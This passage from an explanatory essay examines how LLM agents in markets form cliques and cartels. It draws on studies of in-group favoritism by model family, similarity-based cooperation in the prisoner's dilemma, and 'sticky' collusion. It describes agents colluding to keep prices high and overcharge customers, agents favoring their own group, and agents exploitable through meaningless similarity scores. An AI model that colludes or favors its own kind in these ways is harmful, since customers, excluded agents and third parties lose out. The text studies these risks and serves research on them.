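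The agents in these experiments could punish a rival only by lowering their own prices, which is a form of partner control. Agents that depend on referrals could withhold work instead, but none of these experiments gave them that option. Tran and Yu's method could test for this kind of punishment. Experimenters could make one member of a referral group cut its price in one copy of the market and skip a check in another, then compare how many referrals it loses in each.

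### Favoritism without an agreement

Agents can also exclude outsiders because each prefers its own group. This favoritism requires no agreement or threat. An agent that favors its group can deal with an outsider without penalty, whereas a cartel member loses partners if it breaks the cartel's rules. Customers and excluded agents may suffer in both cases, but favoritism has no ringleader whose punishment would end it.

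In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave the insider minus the points it gave the outsider.

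Group names alone had a large effect when agents could not keep any points for themselves. Among the twelve OpenAI models that showed a clear effect, the median was about 6 points. It fell to about 2 when agents could keep points, so that giving them away left an agent with fewer. What agents had seen in earlier rounds then mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. This favoritism also extended to strangers with the same group name.

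To find out why, Chen gave agents invented histories. The table shows favoritism for four of the models. Negative numbers mean that the outsider got more:

| What the agent had seen | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favored itself | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone split the points evenly | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Its own group favored the other | −5.0 | −6.4 | −6.7 | −3.2 |
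| Each group favored itself, but this insider had been stingy and this outsider generous | 4.3 | −1.6 | −7.5 | −4.0 |

Agents showed almost no favoritism after seeing even splits, and they favored the other group after seeing their own group do so. Most agents were therefore copying their group's behavior, although Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders more readily than favoritism. The stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group. This is encouraging for partner choice because a reliable outsider can earn their trust, but only if it gets a chance to build a record.

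The size of these effects depends partly on the prompt's wording. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the effect of history disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

The model a company chooses for its agent can also serve as a group label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of nine to 25 agents to agree on a leader or on members to remove. The agents ran on models from up to five families, such as Gemma and Qwen, and had nothing to gain from siding with their own family. They split into factions in all 24 experiments with visible family names and in none of the 12 without them.

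The factions followed the names even when Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled them, so the agents weren't recognizing similar models by their writing. Visible names lowered the success rate from 96% to 81% on average and made agents write 55% more text. But agents lost nothing directly by picking an ally in these games, and Chen's results suggest that a name matters less when agents lose a lot by showing favoritism.

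Group names can also influence whose information agents believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no group, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another.

When the groups were model families, the increase for the model's own family was not statistically significant, but the decrease for another family was. Asking models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. If agents treat warnings about sellers the same way, a cheat's victims may find it harder to convince agents that run on other models.

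### Cooperation between similar agents

Similar agents may also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%.

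The models mostly justified cooperation as being in their own interest. In the running example, suppose A thinks B will match A's choice with probability p and otherwise defect. A's expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so A cooperates if p is above 1/3. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

This kind of cooperation needs neither a shared past nor a threat, which makes it useful between strangers. But for two sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, so the same reasoning could lead copies of one model to overcharge their customers. A cheat might also win some models' trust with a meaningless similarity score. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise.

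### Can exit break up a club?

The freedom to leave should also weaken clubs. If ten agents charge 3 for work that costs 1, an outsider can charge 2 and take their customers, and a member that wants to cut its price can join the outsider. A small clique is especially vulnerable. In the ALIGN experiments, two defectors praised each other but usually earned less than the honest agents.

In the referral example, suppose outsiders would send B referrals worth r a round if the club expelled it. B would then lose 2 − r a round, or 4(2 − r) in total. A price cut gains B 2, so the threat of expulsion deters one only if r is at most 1.5. Skipping a check gains B only 1, so the threat deters carelessness until r reaches 1.75. When r is between 1.5 and 1.75, the threat still deters carelessness but can't stop B from undercutting the cartel.

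Reputation can widen this gap. Outsiders have good reason to avoid an agent that the club expelled for careless work, but not one that it expelled for low prices. Competing networks can therefore weaken cartels without protecting cheats, as long as outsiders can find out why a member was expelled.

A price-cutter also does better if its rivals don't match its price. B then gains 2 a round, or 10 over the five rounds it can expect, which is more than the 8 it loses in referrals. Exclusion alone would deter B only if the club's referrals were worth at least 2.5 a round.

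Exit fails to break up a club when outsiders can't provide what its members provide. Kominers (2020) points out that firms can raise a price-cutter's costs by refusing to share production with it. A newcomer that needs the same help can't undercut them, and Kominers finds that new entrants may even make collusion easier. A club may also drive outsiders out of business. Marshall, Marx and Samkharadze (2025) argue that this benefits cartels by reducing competition and giving their members fewer opportunities to cheat in secret. They report supporting evidence from cartels that the European Commission prosecuted.

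Customers leave only if they know about a better offer. Someone who has never seen a price below 3 may think 3 is fair, just as participants in Anthropic's market didn't notice that weaker agents had got them worse deals. The problem is worse if customers rely on agents that contact only a few sellers or take the first proposal.

Members may also stay when they would gain by leaving. Chen created three groups with very different wealth and offered each agent a free move to another group. On eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, no agent accepted any offer, and on six others at most 10% of agents did. Agents usually said they stayed because members of their group had supported them. An invitation from a richer group persuaded 93% of GPT-4o agents but almost no agents on several stronger models.

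Mistreatment had a much larger effect. When two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds and the rest went along, 92% to 100% of agents on fourteen of the fifteen models gave up three of their ten points to leave. Agents also left when another group mistreated them, if they could join a neutral third group. Few members might therefore leave a cartel that treats them well and overcharges only its customers. Leaving also puts an agent at a disadvantage, because on most models, agents dividing points between an established member and a newcomer gave the newcomer about a tenth of the points.

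Replacing one member does not necessarily end collusion. In experiments with pairs of colluding agents, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that a newcomer often began colluding too as long as collusion was still rewarded, even if the newcomer ran on a different model.

### People outside the deal

A cartel's customers can at least leave if they find another seller, but people harmed by a deal they aren't part of have no partner to leave.

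Suppose A pays B to flood a public forum with advertisements. Each gains 2 a round, and the forum's users together lose 5. A and B are both satisfied, so neither has a reason to leave. If B refuses because of the harm, A can hire another seller, and B loses a client. Partner choice then penalizes B for trying to avoid the harm, and the better A's outside option is, the less B can achieve by refusing.

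Other clients could refuse to deal with both agents. But unlike an agent that leaves a cheat to protect itself, these clients would be giving up good partners to protect strangers, so each has a reason to leave the boycott to others. An agreement among competing clients to boycott the agents could also be illegal if it restricts competition without a business justification. Unless enough clients are willing to boycott the agents anyway, the forum's users need someone with authority over A and B, such as the forum's operator or a court.
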